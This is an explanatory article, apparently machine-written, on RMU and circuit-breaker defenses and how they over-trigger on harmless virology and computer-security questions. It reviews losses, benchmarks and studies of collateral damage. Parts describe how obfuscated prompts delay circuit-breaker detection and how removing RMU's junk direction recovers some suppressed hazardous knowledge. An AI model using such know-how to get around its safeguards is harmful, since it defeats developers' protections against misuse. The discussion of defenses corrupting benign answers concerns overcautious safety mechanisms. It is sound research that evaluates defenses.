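# False triggering of unlearning and rerouting defenses on harmless questions near dangerous topics

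## What do these defenses do inside the model?

Unlearning and rerouting defenses are safety methods that change how a large language model processes dangerous material. A developer trains a finished model a little further (fine-tuning) until a question about making influenza more virulent disrupts its internal calculations. The model then produces gibberish, a wrong answer or a refusal. Harmless questions on nearby subjects can have the same effect, so a nursing student who asks how a vaccine strain differs from a wild virus, or an administrator who asks about a firewall, may get nonsense intended for an attacker.

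The two main methods date from 2024. Li, Pan and colleagues introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Later that year, Zou, Phan and colleagues built on it in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) with Representation Rerouting (RR), the best-known form of what they call circuit breaking. RMU is still among the most widely used unlearning methods, according to *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), which proposes a rival method.

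Both groups were responding to a weakness of refusal training, in which a developer teaches a model to decline harmful requests. This training leaves the dangerous capability intact, so a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get past the training, can still elicit it. RMU and RR target the capability itself, or at least the internal states that carry it.

### Activations, and two bodies of text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer updates the numbers, using their current values and information from earlier tokens. The list after a given layer is the token's activation at that layer. Each activation has 4,096 numbers in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta on which Zou and colleagues tested RR. The model uses the last layer's activation to compute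 a score for every possible next token.

An activation is a vector, with a direction and a length (its norm). During the original training, the later layers adapted to activations with certain directions and lengths, and they work poorly on very different ones. Both defenses exploit this through activation corruption, which means altering activations partway through the model so that every later layer works from bad input.

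Training uses a forget set, the text on which activations should change, and a retain set, the text on which they should stay the same. RMU's forget set came from biology papers and hacking material, and its retain set came from Wikipedia. RR's forget set, which Zou and colleagues call the circuit breaker set, consisted of machine-written harmful exchanges, and its retain set consisted of ordinary chat.

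### RMU: push everything hazardous to one distant point

In RMU, the developer first picks a random direction $\mathbf{u}$, a vector with as many entries as an activation. The developer draws each entry uniformly between 0 and 1, scales the vector to length 1, and keeps it fixed throughout training. The target is the single point $c\,\mathbf{u}$, where the number $c$ sets how far along $\mathbf{u}$ the target lies.

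Training uses two copies of the model, one frozen and one that changes. For each token $t$ in the forget set, the forget loss is the squared distance between the changing model's activation at a chosen layer $\ell$ and the target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \text{average of } \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2$$

For each token in the retain set, the retain loss is the squared distance between the changing model's activation and the frozen model's:

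$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \text{average of } \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t) \rVert^2$$

Fine-tuning minimizes $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where the weight $\alpha$ sets the price of disturbing harmless text. Li and colleagues found it enough to update three layers, $\ell-2$, $\ell-1$ and $\ell$, and within those only the blocks (known as MLPs) that process each token by itself. When they wanted to remove both biology and cybersecurity, they alternated between the two, one update each. Their settings differed a good deal between models:

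| Model | Layer $\ell$ | Scale $c$ | Retain weight $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7 | 6.5 | 1,200 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7 | 300 | 1,600 |
| Yi-34B | 15 | 300 | 350 |

As a toy example of how the losses work, suppose activations had two numbers, and a token in a hazardous text had the activation (3, −4), which has length 5. Let $\mathbf{u}$ be (0.6, 0.8) and $c$ be 20, so the target is (12, 16), which is four times as long as the original activation and points in a different direction. The forget loss for this token starts at 9² + 20² = 481 and falls to zero only when the model being trained produces the target activation. If fine-tuning also shifts the activation of a token from the retain set by half a unit in any direction, the squared distance is 0.25. At Zephyr's $\alpha$ of 1,200, that adds 300 to the total loss, more than half of what the hazardous token adds when its activation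 is unchanged.

Training pushes every hazardous token toward the same target, whatever the passage is about. *Forget What Comes Next* describes the result as a collapse to a single point. If training succeeded perfectly, tokens from passages on anthrax and smallpox would reach the next layer as the same vector.

An earlier version of the method steered hazardous activations toward a direction associated with a novice's knowledge. Li and colleagues switched to a random direction after finding that the unlearning came from making the activations longer and hardly depended on the direction.

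The target's length $c$ has to be large relative to the length of the existing activations. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) held $c$ at 6.5 and applied RMU at successively higher layers of Zephyr-7B. RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 and failed from layer 11 on. In the higher layers, the activations were already longer than 6.5, and training did not change their length. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, avoids the problem by setting the target's length to a multiple of each activation's original length. They used a multiple of five in their main results.

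The effect on the model's output varies. Dang and colleagues derived that activations near $c\,\mathbf{u}$ should make the scores for the next token more random, and they checked the scores on 3,260 questions. The RMU model's highest score for each token it generated tended to be lower than the original model's, meaning it was less confident. In free text, the output can be visibly broken. In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) asked an RMU model about a mutation that makes influenza resistant to an antiviral drug, and it printed the word "The" followed by a long run of blank lines. On multiple-choice questions the damage is harder to see, because a user can't tell from one answer that the defense was triggered. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) applied RMU to a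 small Google model, and the share of questions on which it chose option A rose from 25% to 62%.

### RR: turn the arrow away from where it was

RR drops the fixed target. It asks only that the new activation on harmful text should have nothing in common, in direction, with the activation the original model had there. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposites:

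$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RR}} = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{a_{\text{new}} \cdot a_{\text{orig}}}{\lVert a_{\text{new}}\rVert\,\lVert a_{\text{orig}}\rVert}\right)$$

The clip at zero (a function called ReLU) means that training gains nothing by going past a right angle.

In the toy example, the original activation is (3, −4). Before training, the new arrow is identical to it and the loss is 1. If the new model outputs (5, 0), the cosine is 15/25, or 0.6. At (4, 3) the arrows are at right angles and the loss is 0. It is also 0 at (8, 6), which is twice as long, and at (−3, 4), which points the opposite way. So RMU pushes all hazardous tokens toward one destination, while RR penalizes only directions within 90 degrees of each token's original one. No term in the RR loss rewards longer arrows, but they often appear anyway. Zou and colleagues saw activation lengths rise dramatically once the defense had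 fired.

The retain loss is much like RMU's, the plain distance between new and original activations on the retain set, without the square. What differs is the timing. With $T$ training steps in all, step $t$ weights the two losses by

$$c_s = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad c_r = \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T},$$

where $c_s$ multiplies the rerouting loss and $c_r$ the retain loss. For Llama-3, Zou and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10 and $T$ to 150. Training therefore starts with weights of 10 and 0, all disruption and no protection, passes through 7.5 and 2.5 at the halfway mark, and ends at 5 and 5.

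They applied the losses at layers 10 and 20 and inserted LoRA adapters into layers 0 to 20. These adapters are small add-on matrices that training adjusts while the original weights stay frozen. Training took 20 minutes on a single GPU. Because Llama-3 already refuses many requests, they also removed the user's request from the harmful exchanges and kept only the harmful reply. With the request included, the model would have been in a refusing state during training, and the loss would have disrupted the refusal.

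The cosine loss was one of several options, and Zou and colleagues also tried RMU's loss in the same setup. With RMU's loss, training failed to converge on Llama-3. It converged on Mistral-7B, and the resulting model let through fewer attacks than the RR model (2.8% against 7.0%) but scored lower on a test of conversation (7.1 against 7.5).

### The detector nobody wrote

Neither recipe contains a rule for spotting dangerous text, but weights that do well on both losses must include some computation that separates it from harmless text. Questions arrive without labels, and the same weights process a question about anthrax and one about baker's yeast. In the RMU toy case, those weights have to send the anthrax question to (12, 16) and leave the yeast question where it was. Only the content of the text distinguishes the two questions, so the computation that separates them works as a classifier,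 whatever form it takes.

This is an interpretation, and Zou and colleagues describe their method differently. They contrast RR with defenses that try to classify inputs as attacks. They argue that a model has to pass through certain internal states to produce a harmful answer, however the attacker words the request, so a developer can block those states without foreseeing the wording. They may be right about what RR responds to, but RR still has to distinguish harmful states from harmless ones, and any method that does this can make mistakes.

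Several findings fit the detector reading. Arditi and Chughtai compared an RMU model with its original on hazardous prompts and saw the two sets of activations diverge at the layer RMU had targeted, with a sudden jump in length. They summarize RMU as injecting a large "junk" vector in hazardous contexts and otherwise doing nothing. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) likens RMU to a step function that distorts every token after it detects a hazardous concept. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, model unlearning as a backdoor, a hidden trigger that training accidentally creates.

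There is also evidence that the line extends past the training examples. While training Yi-34B, Li and colleagues tracked activation lengths on general biology and computing texts that they had left out of the loss. Lengths on the forget set shot up after about 200 steps; on these other texts they stayed close to the original. Nobody had told the model that general biology was to be spared. (Average lengths can hide individual questions on which the defense did fire.)

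The model's activations show when RR triggers. Zou and colleagues prefilled the model's reply with the first words of a drug recipe. At layer 10 and above, the activations diverged from the original model's while the model was still processing those words. When they gave Mistral-7B the same opening with the drug's name broken up by hyphens, the activations diverged only after the model had started writing, so the obfuscation delayed recognition but did not prevent it.

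A model's activations already contain the information such a detector needs before anyone applies a defense. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) trained small classifiers to sort individual activations into circuit breaker text (harmful replies) and retain text (everyday chat). They were right 99.7% of the time on the original Llama-3 and 99.9% on the RR version, so RR probably didn't need to create the distinction and could use the existing one. However, the classifiers were tested on held-out samples from the same two datasets, which are easy to tell apart. The results don't show how the classifiers would sort a benign neighbor, a harmless question that shares its vocabulary or subject with the forget set.

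Arditi and Chughtai estimated the junk direction in the RMU model and stopped the model from writing along it. The model produced coherent text again but recovered only about 71% of the lost accuracy on hazardous biology and 45% on cybersecurity, so detection plus junk doesn't fully explain what RMU does. They guess that RMU took over neurons that used to carry the hazardous knowledge and redirected their output toward junk, so that the same neurons are involved in both the detection and the damage. Their preliminary experiments on this were inconclusive.

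A second complication is that these defenses can change a model's behavior outside hazardous contexts, so "otherwise do nothing" is at best an approximation. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced RMU's random target with a vector associated with truthfulness. The models still unlearned, but they also scored higher on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that is unrelated to the forget set.

Zou and colleagues built the detector explicitly by training classifiers on the same two datasets and halting generation whenever a token's activation looked harmful. They set the threshold so that false alarms roughly matched RR's. Averaged over five test settings on Llama-3, harmful requests succeeded 32.6% of the time against the undefended model, 6.8% against the better classifier, and 3.1% against RR. The classifier therefore achieved most of RR's reduction, although the attackers did not know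 it was there.

An explicit detector also has a threshold that developers can adjust after training. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) uses a gate that compares each input with clusters of forget text and intervenes when the similarity exceeds 0.55. With the threshold at 0.3 or lower, the gate intervened on a large share of inputs, including ones it should have left alone. RMU and RR have no such threshold. Which inputs trigger them depends on the training texts, on $c$ and $\alpha$, and on when the developer stops training.

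### WMDP and MMLU

To find out which questions a defense affects, researchers need to test the model on both hazardous and harmless ones. For RMU, they usually use WMDP for the hazardous questions and MMLU for the harmless ones.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, came out with RMU. It has 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and consultants wrote them from threat models of how an attacker would proceed, at a cost of more than $200,000. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question. One sample question is which mutation often arises in one stretch of the poliovirus genome when laboratories adapt the virus to cell culture. The model's answer is the letter it scores highest, and random guessing gets 25% right.

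A public test of real weapons knowledge would itself be a hazard. Li and colleagues got round this by sorting knowledge into three levels and testing the middle one:

| Level | Biology | Cybersecurity | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| General (green) | Mitochondria power the cell | Ransomware is a type of malware | Keep |
| Precursor (yellow) | Expert virology, such as reverse genetics | Groundwork for finding vulnerabilities, such as reverse engineering | Measure and remove |
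| Weapon (red) | A recipe for smallpox | The means to attack a power grid | Remove by removing yellow |

The scheme assumes that yellow knowledge is a good proxy for red, and some evidence supports this. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and Zephyr-7B's accuracy on these was close to its accuracy on the public ones both before and after RMU. But yellow knowledge is also dual-use. Vaccine researchers use reverse genetics, and defenders reverse-engineer malware, so even a defense that removed only yellow knowledge would make the model less useful to legitimate users. The team limited this harm by favoring offensive knowledge over defensive when they chose questions. They did not apply RMU to chemistry because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

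A low WMDP score is taken as a sign that a model lacks the knowledge an attacker needs. That inference is weak for RMU, given how much accuracy Arditi and Chughtai recovered by removing the junk that RMU adds to the model's activations. The score is reliable evidence that the defense triggers on WMDP's "yellow" questions, which cover material close to hazardous knowledge, when nobody is tampering with the model.

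MMLU, an older test in the same four-option format, is used to check whether the model keeps its general knowledge. It covers 57 subjects, from law to physics. Researchers use the overall score to look for broad damage and individual subject scores to look for damage near the target. The subjects closest to the target are virology and computer security, followed by college biology and college computer science. The overall score is a poor guide to damage in these subjects. If every subject counted equally, a loss of 20 points in both virology and computer security would lower the average by only 0.7 points. RMU's losses fall heavily on those two subjects.

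### Counting right and wrong firings

Once one treats the defense as a detector, the standard vocabulary for detectors applies. Here is an invented example with 1,000 questions, 50 of them harmful:

| | Defense fires | Defense does not fire |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful question | 45 | 5 |
| Benign question | 38 | 912 |

Recall, the share of harmful questions on which the defense fires, is 45 of 50, or 90%. The false-positive rate, the share of benign questions on which it fires, is 38 of 950, or 4%. Precision, the share of firings that fall on harmful questions, is 45 of 83, or 54%. Nearly half the firings in this example fall on benign questions, despite the low false-positive rate, because benign questions outnumber harmful ones by 19 to 1. Changing that ratio would change precision but not recall or the false-positive rate, so long as the kinds of harmful and benign questions stay the same.

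Benchmarks rarely count how often a defense fires. They report accuracy, and the drop in accuracy understates the false-positive rate, partly because a corrupted model still guesses right about a quarter of the time on four-option questions. Suppose a model would normally get 80% of the questions on some subject right, and the defense fires on half the questions, whether or not the model knew the answer. The expected score is half of 80% plus half of 25%, or 52.5%. Accuracy drops by only 27.5 points, although the defense fired on 50% of the questions.

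Over-triggering, which is activation corruption on a benign question, also differs from over-refusal, which is declining a harmless request by whatever mechanism. A model with ordinary refusal training over-refuses when it apologizes and declines to explain how to kill a Linux process, but this need not involve activation corruption. An RMU model that picks the wrong option on an introductory virology question has over-triggered without refusing anything. The difference affects measurement because researchers often detect refusals by searching for stock phrases of apology, which do not appear in corrupted output such as a page of blank lines. When Zou and colleagues tested RR on real conversations, they therefore also measured perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model. They did this to catch gibberish, but neither check would detect a fluent wrong answer.

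## How much virology and computer security is lost?

On the smallest model that Li and colleagues tested, RMU wiped out almost all the virology that MMLU can measure and about half the computer security. They ran three open models before and after removing hazardous biology and cybersecurity. The figures are the percentage of questions each model got right:

| | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
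|---|---|---|---|
| *MMLU subjects, meant to survive* | | | |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| Computer security | 65 → 45 | 84 → 46 | 80 → 58 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| College computer science | 50 → 49 | 63 → 57 | 64 → 67 |
| All of MMLU | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| *WMDP, meant to go* | | | |
| Biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
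| Cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |

After unlearning with RMU, Yi-34B scored slightly below random guessing in virology. Its scores in college biology and college computer science, which are less closely related to the targeted knowledge, fell slightly or not at all. Li and colleagues wrote that RMU "unlearns too much: it removes introductory virology and computer security knowledge". They attributed this partly to the Wikipedia retain set, which did little to specify which biology or security knowledge RMU should preserve.

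### Measuring from the level of guessing

Guessing alone scores 25%, so a fall from 52.4 to 25.9 is much worse than "half the score" suggests. A better measure is the share of above-chance accuracy that the model kept:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{score after} - 25}{\text{score before} - 25}$$

For Zephyr's virology this is 0.9/27.4, or about 3%. For computer security it is 20/40, or 50%, and for college biology 38.2/43.1, or 89%.

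| Share of above-chance accuracy kept | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 3% | none | 37% |
| Computer security | 50% | 36% | 60% |
| College biology | 89% | 92% | 98% |
| WMDP biology | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 17% | 16% | 21% |

These shares also give a rough estimate of how often the defense fires. If firing turns any answer into a random guess, as in the earlier worked example, the share lost equals the share of questions on which the defense fired. For Zephyr, that is about 97% in virology, 50% in computer security and 11% in college biology. If firing leaves some answers intact, the true rates are higher.

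The samples are small, with 166 virology questions and 100 computer security questions in MMLU. The scores above correspond to whole numbers of right answers out of those totals (Zephyr went from 87 right to 43 in virology). A score of 45% on 100 questions has a standard error of 5 points, so Zephyr's true accuracy on computer security questions of this kind could be anywhere from about 35% to 55%, and the share it kept anywhere from 25% to 75%. Luck is unlikely to explain the fall, because it is nearly three standard errors and the other two models fell further. The changes in college computer science, also 100 questions, could all be noise. The odd-looking result that Zephyr kept less of its virology than of its hazardous biology could be noise too.

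Taking the highest-scored letter as the model's answer also hides how often the model would fail to give one. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) tested the RMU version of Zephyr that Li and colleagues had released, and allowed for failures to answer. The model's accuracy on WMDP biology was 14.6%, well below chance, but 39.1% on the questions it answered, which implies that it answered fewer than four in ten. The original model answered nearly all of them. Those questions are hazardous, but if the same thing happens with harmless virology questions, a student would often get no usable answer where the benchmark records a wrong letter.

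### Three older methods did more general damage

Li and colleagues compared RMU with three existing unlearning methods on Zephyr. LLMU trains the model to predict the forget text badly while keeping its output on ordinary text close to the original model's. SCRUB alternates between moving the model's predictions away from the original model's on forget text and moving them closer on retain text. SSD (Selective Synaptic Dampening) shrinks weights that matter more to the forget text than to the retain text.

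| Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | Virology | Computer security | College biology | All MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | 44.0 | 52.4 | 65 | 68.1 | 58.1 |
| LLMU | 59.5 | 39.5 | 37.4 | 53 | 54.2 | 44.7 |
| SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 62 | 53.5 | 51.2 |
| SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 38.0 | 52 | 46.5 | 40.7 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 25.9 | 45 | 63.2 | 57.1 |

LLMU did worst at its intended task, lowering accuracy by 13 points on general knowledge but only 4 on hazardous biology. It also cut the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of chat ability, from 7.33 to 1.00, whereas the model scored 7.10 after RMU. SCRUB and SSD removed more of the hazardous knowledge but, like LLMU, lowered accuracy in every subject.

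RMU is clearly the best of the four methods at sparing distant subjects, but it has the lowest score of all in both virology and computer security. None of the methods removed hazardous biology while preserving virology. SCRUB arguably came closest, keeping 49% of Zephyr's above-chance accuracy on WMDP biology and 56% in virology. That gap is still very small, and half the hazardous knowledge remains.

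The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the older methods. SCRUB and SSD were built for image classifiers, and Li and colleagues note that SCRUB does poorly without most of the relevant training data. But LLMU also did poorly when Doshi and Stickland used it to remove WMDP biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B, lowering MMLU accuracy from 65.1% to 51.2%. RMU was better overall in their tests, but it also reduced that model's general performance. Scores generally dropped by more than 5% on both MMLU and MT-Bench, and the one clear exception was Zephyr with RMU on WMDP. They also found training highly erratic, with large differences between checkpoints from the same settings, so a single RMU model may not show how well the method usually works.

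### Why overall MMLU barely moves

MMLU has roughly 14,000 test questions. *ICCU* (2026), which proposes another unlearning method, pools them all into one score, as is common. Zephyr lost 44 right answers in virology and 20 in computer security, which together lower the pooled score by 64/14,000, or about 0.46 percentage points.

The overall score fell by 1.0 point, or about 140 questions. On the pooled count, two subjects with 2% of the questions account for nearly half of that loss. Even if a model answered all 266 questions in these subjects correctly before unlearning and all of them wrongly afterwards, overall MMLU would fall by only 1.9 points.

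Much of the later literature reports only the MMLU average, which can hide losses in individual subjects. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, reran RMU on Zephyr and compared it with their own more selective variant. Overall MMLU was 56.9 for RMU and 57.1 for the variant. The 0.2-point gap is about 28 questions, fewer than RMU loses in virology alone, so it can't show whether the variant spares virology.

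*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* has the same problem. Its method lowered Zephyr's WMDP cybersecurity score from 43.10 to 26.47 and its overall MMLU score from 58.90 to 58.05, a loss of about 120 MMLU questions. Losing all above-chance accuracy in computer security would account for about 40 questions, so the reported drop is compatible with either total loss in that subject or none.

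The test setup has hardly changed either. *UnlearningSoup* (September 2026) still starts from Zephyr-7B, combines the WMDP biology and cybersecurity scores into one number, and uses MMLU as its retained set.

Results on slightly newer models are also mostly averages. When Dang and colleagues applied Adaptive RMU at layer 7 of Llama-3-8B, WMDP biology fell from 71.2% to 29.3% and MMLU from 62.0% to 60.0%. On Mistral-7B, MMLU fell from 58.7% to 55.7%. Both MMLU drops are larger than the one Li and colleagues found with RMU on Zephyr, and either is large enough to include a complete loss of virology.

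Dang and colleagues' later work on random perturbations is a partial exception. They singled out college biology and computer security as the MMLU subjects closest to the forget sets, but left out virology, which had the worst losses in 2024. Subject-level collapse isn't peculiar to RMU. When they unlearned Llama-3-8B with a version of Negative Preference Optimization, which treats forget texts as answers the model should avoid, accuracy on college biology fell to 30.5%, close to guessing. Adding random noise to the retain activations during training brought it back to 55.5%, but weakened the unlearning, raising accuracy on the forget tasks from 27.9% to 33.2%.

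The 2024 figures describe RMU with a Wikipedia retain set on models that are now about three years old. They show that a model can lose nearly all its knowledge of a neighboring subject without the loss showing up in the headline score, but they are not an estimate of how much virology a current model would lose.

### Chemistry, and a warning from law

The makeup of the WMDP chemistry test may explain why Li and colleagues doubted that the benefits of unlearning chemistry would outweigh the drawbacks, and did not unlearn it. The largest category is general knowledge, with 127 of the 408 questions. They define it as fundamental science about the target materials and their properties, much of which is presumably ordinary chemistry.

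RMU targeted only biology and cybersecurity, so the models' chemistry scores show whether it also damaged other knowledge. Those scores changed little. Zephyr stayed at 45.8, Yi fell from 58.6 to 55.4, and Mixtral fell from 55.2 to 54.7. SSD, which had the same targets, cut Zephyr's chemistry score by 12 points.

Dang and colleagues skipped chemistry in the Adaptive RMU work because no chemistry forget set was public. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) instead trained on 2,000 of the WMDP questions themselves, with 800 for testing. It removed biology, chemistry and cybersecurity one after another in random order. The new method's composite score stayed above 0.87 after all three, while most competing methods dropped to 0.65 or below. But the retain data came from language and social science, so a good score is little evidence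 that harmless chemistry survived. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (November 2026) also tests on all three WMDP subjects and reports hazardous accuracy close to chance. It uses MMLU to measure what survives, and an MMLU average would hide damage to chemistry just as it hides damage to virology. A before-and-after score on MMLU's own chemistry subjects would settle the doubt that Li and colleagues had.

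Their experiments on harmless fields give some idea of what to expect. They trained RMU to forget law, physics or economics from textbooks and checked a related subject each time:

| Field removed | Accuracy in that field | Related subject | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 56.7 → 27.8 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 37.0 |
| Physics | 38.8 → 27.0 | College and high school mathematics | 34.6 → 29.2 |
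| Economics | 60.2 → 27.3 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 41.2 |

Zephyr kept only 26% of its above-chance accuracy in jurisprudence but 79% in econometrics, so the damage depends a good deal on the pair of subjects. Li and colleagues had picked these fields because they seemed relatively separate from the rest of MMLU. Adaptive RMU did much worse on the same benchmark. When Dang and colleagues applied it at layer 7 of Zephyr, accuracy on the rest of MMLU fell from 58.9% to 39.4%, which they called excessive unlearning.

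### Was some of the virology meant to go?

Some of the virology loss may not be a mistake. Li and colleagues set out to remove "yellow" knowledge, including expert virology, and 228 of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions are in a category called dual-use virology. If some MMLU virology questions require the same knowledge, even a perfectly precise defense would lower the MMLU virology score.

Hazardous questions in the MMLU virology test are a weak excuse for Zephyr's loss, because the loss is so large. If half the questions were hazardous, a precise defense would have left Zephyr with half its above-chance accuracy, for a score of 38.7%, but it scored 25.9%. Nearly every question would have to be hazardous to justify that drop, or at least about seven in ten after allowing for sampling error. Li and colleagues themselves describe the lost knowledge as introductory. The excuse is more plausible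 for Mixtral, whose score would be explained if about 63% of the questions were hazardous. Nobody seems to have sorted the 166 questions by hazard, which would be an easy way to check.

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, found errors in 57% of the virology questions they sampled, compared with an estimated 6.49% for MMLU as a whole. That may explain why GPT-4, with no unlearning, scored 93.9% in college biology but only 58.2% in virology when Li and colleagues tested it. Models lose marks for correct answers when the answer key is wrong, so the original models probably knew more virology than their scores suggest. If the error rate holds for the whole set, only about 70 of the 166 questions are sound. Zephyr's fall from 87 right answers to 43 still shows that RMU changed many of its answers, but "3% kept" is a rough estimate of how much virology knowledge survived.

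Computer security is the clearer case, because Li and colleagues deliberately kept introductory material out of the forget set and the models still lost 40% to 64% of their above-chance accuracy in the subject. They collected the cybersecurity forget set from GitHub with search terms such as "firewall bypass" and "network sniffing". They had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed offensive content and kept only those rated 9 or higher. They instructed the rater to treat textbooks and general information as unrelated unless they contained enough detail to carry out an attack.

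The method has to suppress some knowledge beyond the forget set to work at all. *SHRED* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method that needs no retain set, checked whether the correct answers to WMDP questions shared any long keyword with the forget texts. For biology, 92.9% did, though many of the matches were coincidental. For cybersecurity, only 46.1% did. The test is crude, because an answer that is a number or a short command has no long keyword to match. RMU still pushed WMDP cybersecurity close to chance on all three models, so it must have suppressed a good deal that its training texts never stated. A defense that generalizes from attack manuals to unseen attack questions can also generalize to an introductory question about computer security, and nothing in the Wikipedia retain set was chosen to prevent that.

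## How far does the damage spread from the target topic?

After RMU, Zephyr retained almost no measurable knowledge of virology but kept most of its college biology. MMLU doesn't rank its questions by closeness to the target, so it can't show where between those two subjects the damage fades. Two groups built tests for this. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, generated hundreds of thousands of questions and sorted them by distance from hazardous biology. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, searched for harmless questions that an unlearned model could no longer answer. Their results seem to conflict. Rinberg and colleagues found the most damage on the WMDP questions themselves and much less on closely related questions, but Ko and colleagues found severe damage on closely related questions.

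### Sorting questions by distance

Rinberg and colleagues started from the 1,273 WMDP biology questions. They used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to name the Wikipedia-style topic that each question tested. For example, a question about the production of anthrax toxin was given the topic *Bacillus anthracis*. Many questions shared a topic, which left 584 seed topics. For each seed, a search tool ranked the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to it in meaning, measured by cosine similarity between vectors representing the articles. Claude extracted five to ten facts from each article and used them to write five four-option questions. This produced 352,961 distinct questions, with roughly 2,700 at each rank.

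For the topic *Influenza B virus*, the ranking runs from other influenza viruses to articles with no connection to biology:

| Rank | Examples of articles |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | Influenza A virus, H3N2 |
| 10–50 | Avian influenza, viral pneumonia |
| 50–100 | Rhinovirus, enterovirus |
| 100–250 | Virus-like particle, positive-strand RNA virus |
| 250–500 | Herd immunity, DNA sequencing |
| 500 and above | Berkeley DB (a database program), lists of films |

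Other seeds work less well. The closest article to *Agent Orange*, the herbicide that the US military used, is about a music album of the same name. The next closest are about Citrus Red 2 (a dye), Rainbow Herbicides, a 1975 bombing at LaGuardia Airport, the word "orange", the blood orange and the color orange. Only Rainbow Herbicides is a closely related subject, so a model could lose everything it knew about chemical weapons and still answer questions about the other six.

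The ripple effect is the average accuracy lost at a given distance from the target. Let $\theta$ be the original model, $\theta'$ the unlearned one, $U$ the accuracy on a topic's questions and $d$ the distance between two topics. For a seed topic $c$, the ripple effect at distance $x$ is

$$\mathcal{R}_c(x) = \text{average of } \big[\,U(\theta, c') - U(\theta', c')\,\big] \text{ over topics } c' \text{ with } d(c, c') = x.$$

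If the original model gets 70% of the questions at rank 10 right and the unlearned model gets 55%, the ripple effect at rank 10 is 15 points. Repeating the calculation at every distance gives a curve. For unlearning, the curve should be high near the target and low far away. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately leave open what it should look like in between.

Their main plots show distance as cosine similarity rather than rank, because the same rank can mean different degrees of relatedness for different seeds. The 400th-ranked article for influenza may still be closely related, while the 50th for the Hadza people of Tanzania may already be off topic.

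### The curves for eight methods

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that another team had released. All eight targeted hazardous biology, including the RR version, although Zou and colleagues had designed RR to block harmful replies in general.

| Method | What training does | Accuracy afterward |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | Raises the model's error on forget text relative to its error on retain text | Steep loss at every distance |
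| TAR | Prepares the model to resist an attacker who fine-tunes it | Steep loss at every distance |
| ELM | Teaches the model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject | Smooth recovery with distance |
| RepNoise | Makes activations on harmful text resemble random noise | Largest loss near the target |
| RMU | Pushes activations toward a fixed random vector | Largest loss near the target |
| RMU+LAT | Adds simulated attacks on the activations to RMU's training | Moderate loss near the target |
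| RR | Turns activations at right angles to the originals | Moderate loss near the target, almost none far away |
| PB&J | Removes directions associated with the target from the activations | Moderate loss near the target, almost none far away |

On the questions closest to the target, GradDiff and TAR reduced accuracy to more than 25% below the original model's. For RMU and RR, Rinberg and colleagues published curves but no table of values, so the shapes of the two methods' curves are easier to compare than the sizes of their losses. Some damage remained past rank 50, where the articles for influenza B cover enteroviruses and the viruses that cause the common cold. Earlier evaluations of the same eight methods had used MMLU and found only minimal losses.

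The damage also changed during training. Rinberg and colleagues tested each method at eight checkpoints. RMU's accuracy fell steadily, while ELM's dropped sharply at first and then partly recovered. Across methods, stronger forgetting at rank 1 tended to come with larger losses at ranks 50 and 500. An earlier draft of *RippleBench*, which used a smaller set of questions, found no method clearly ahead, because better unlearning on WMDP generally came with a stronger ripple effect.

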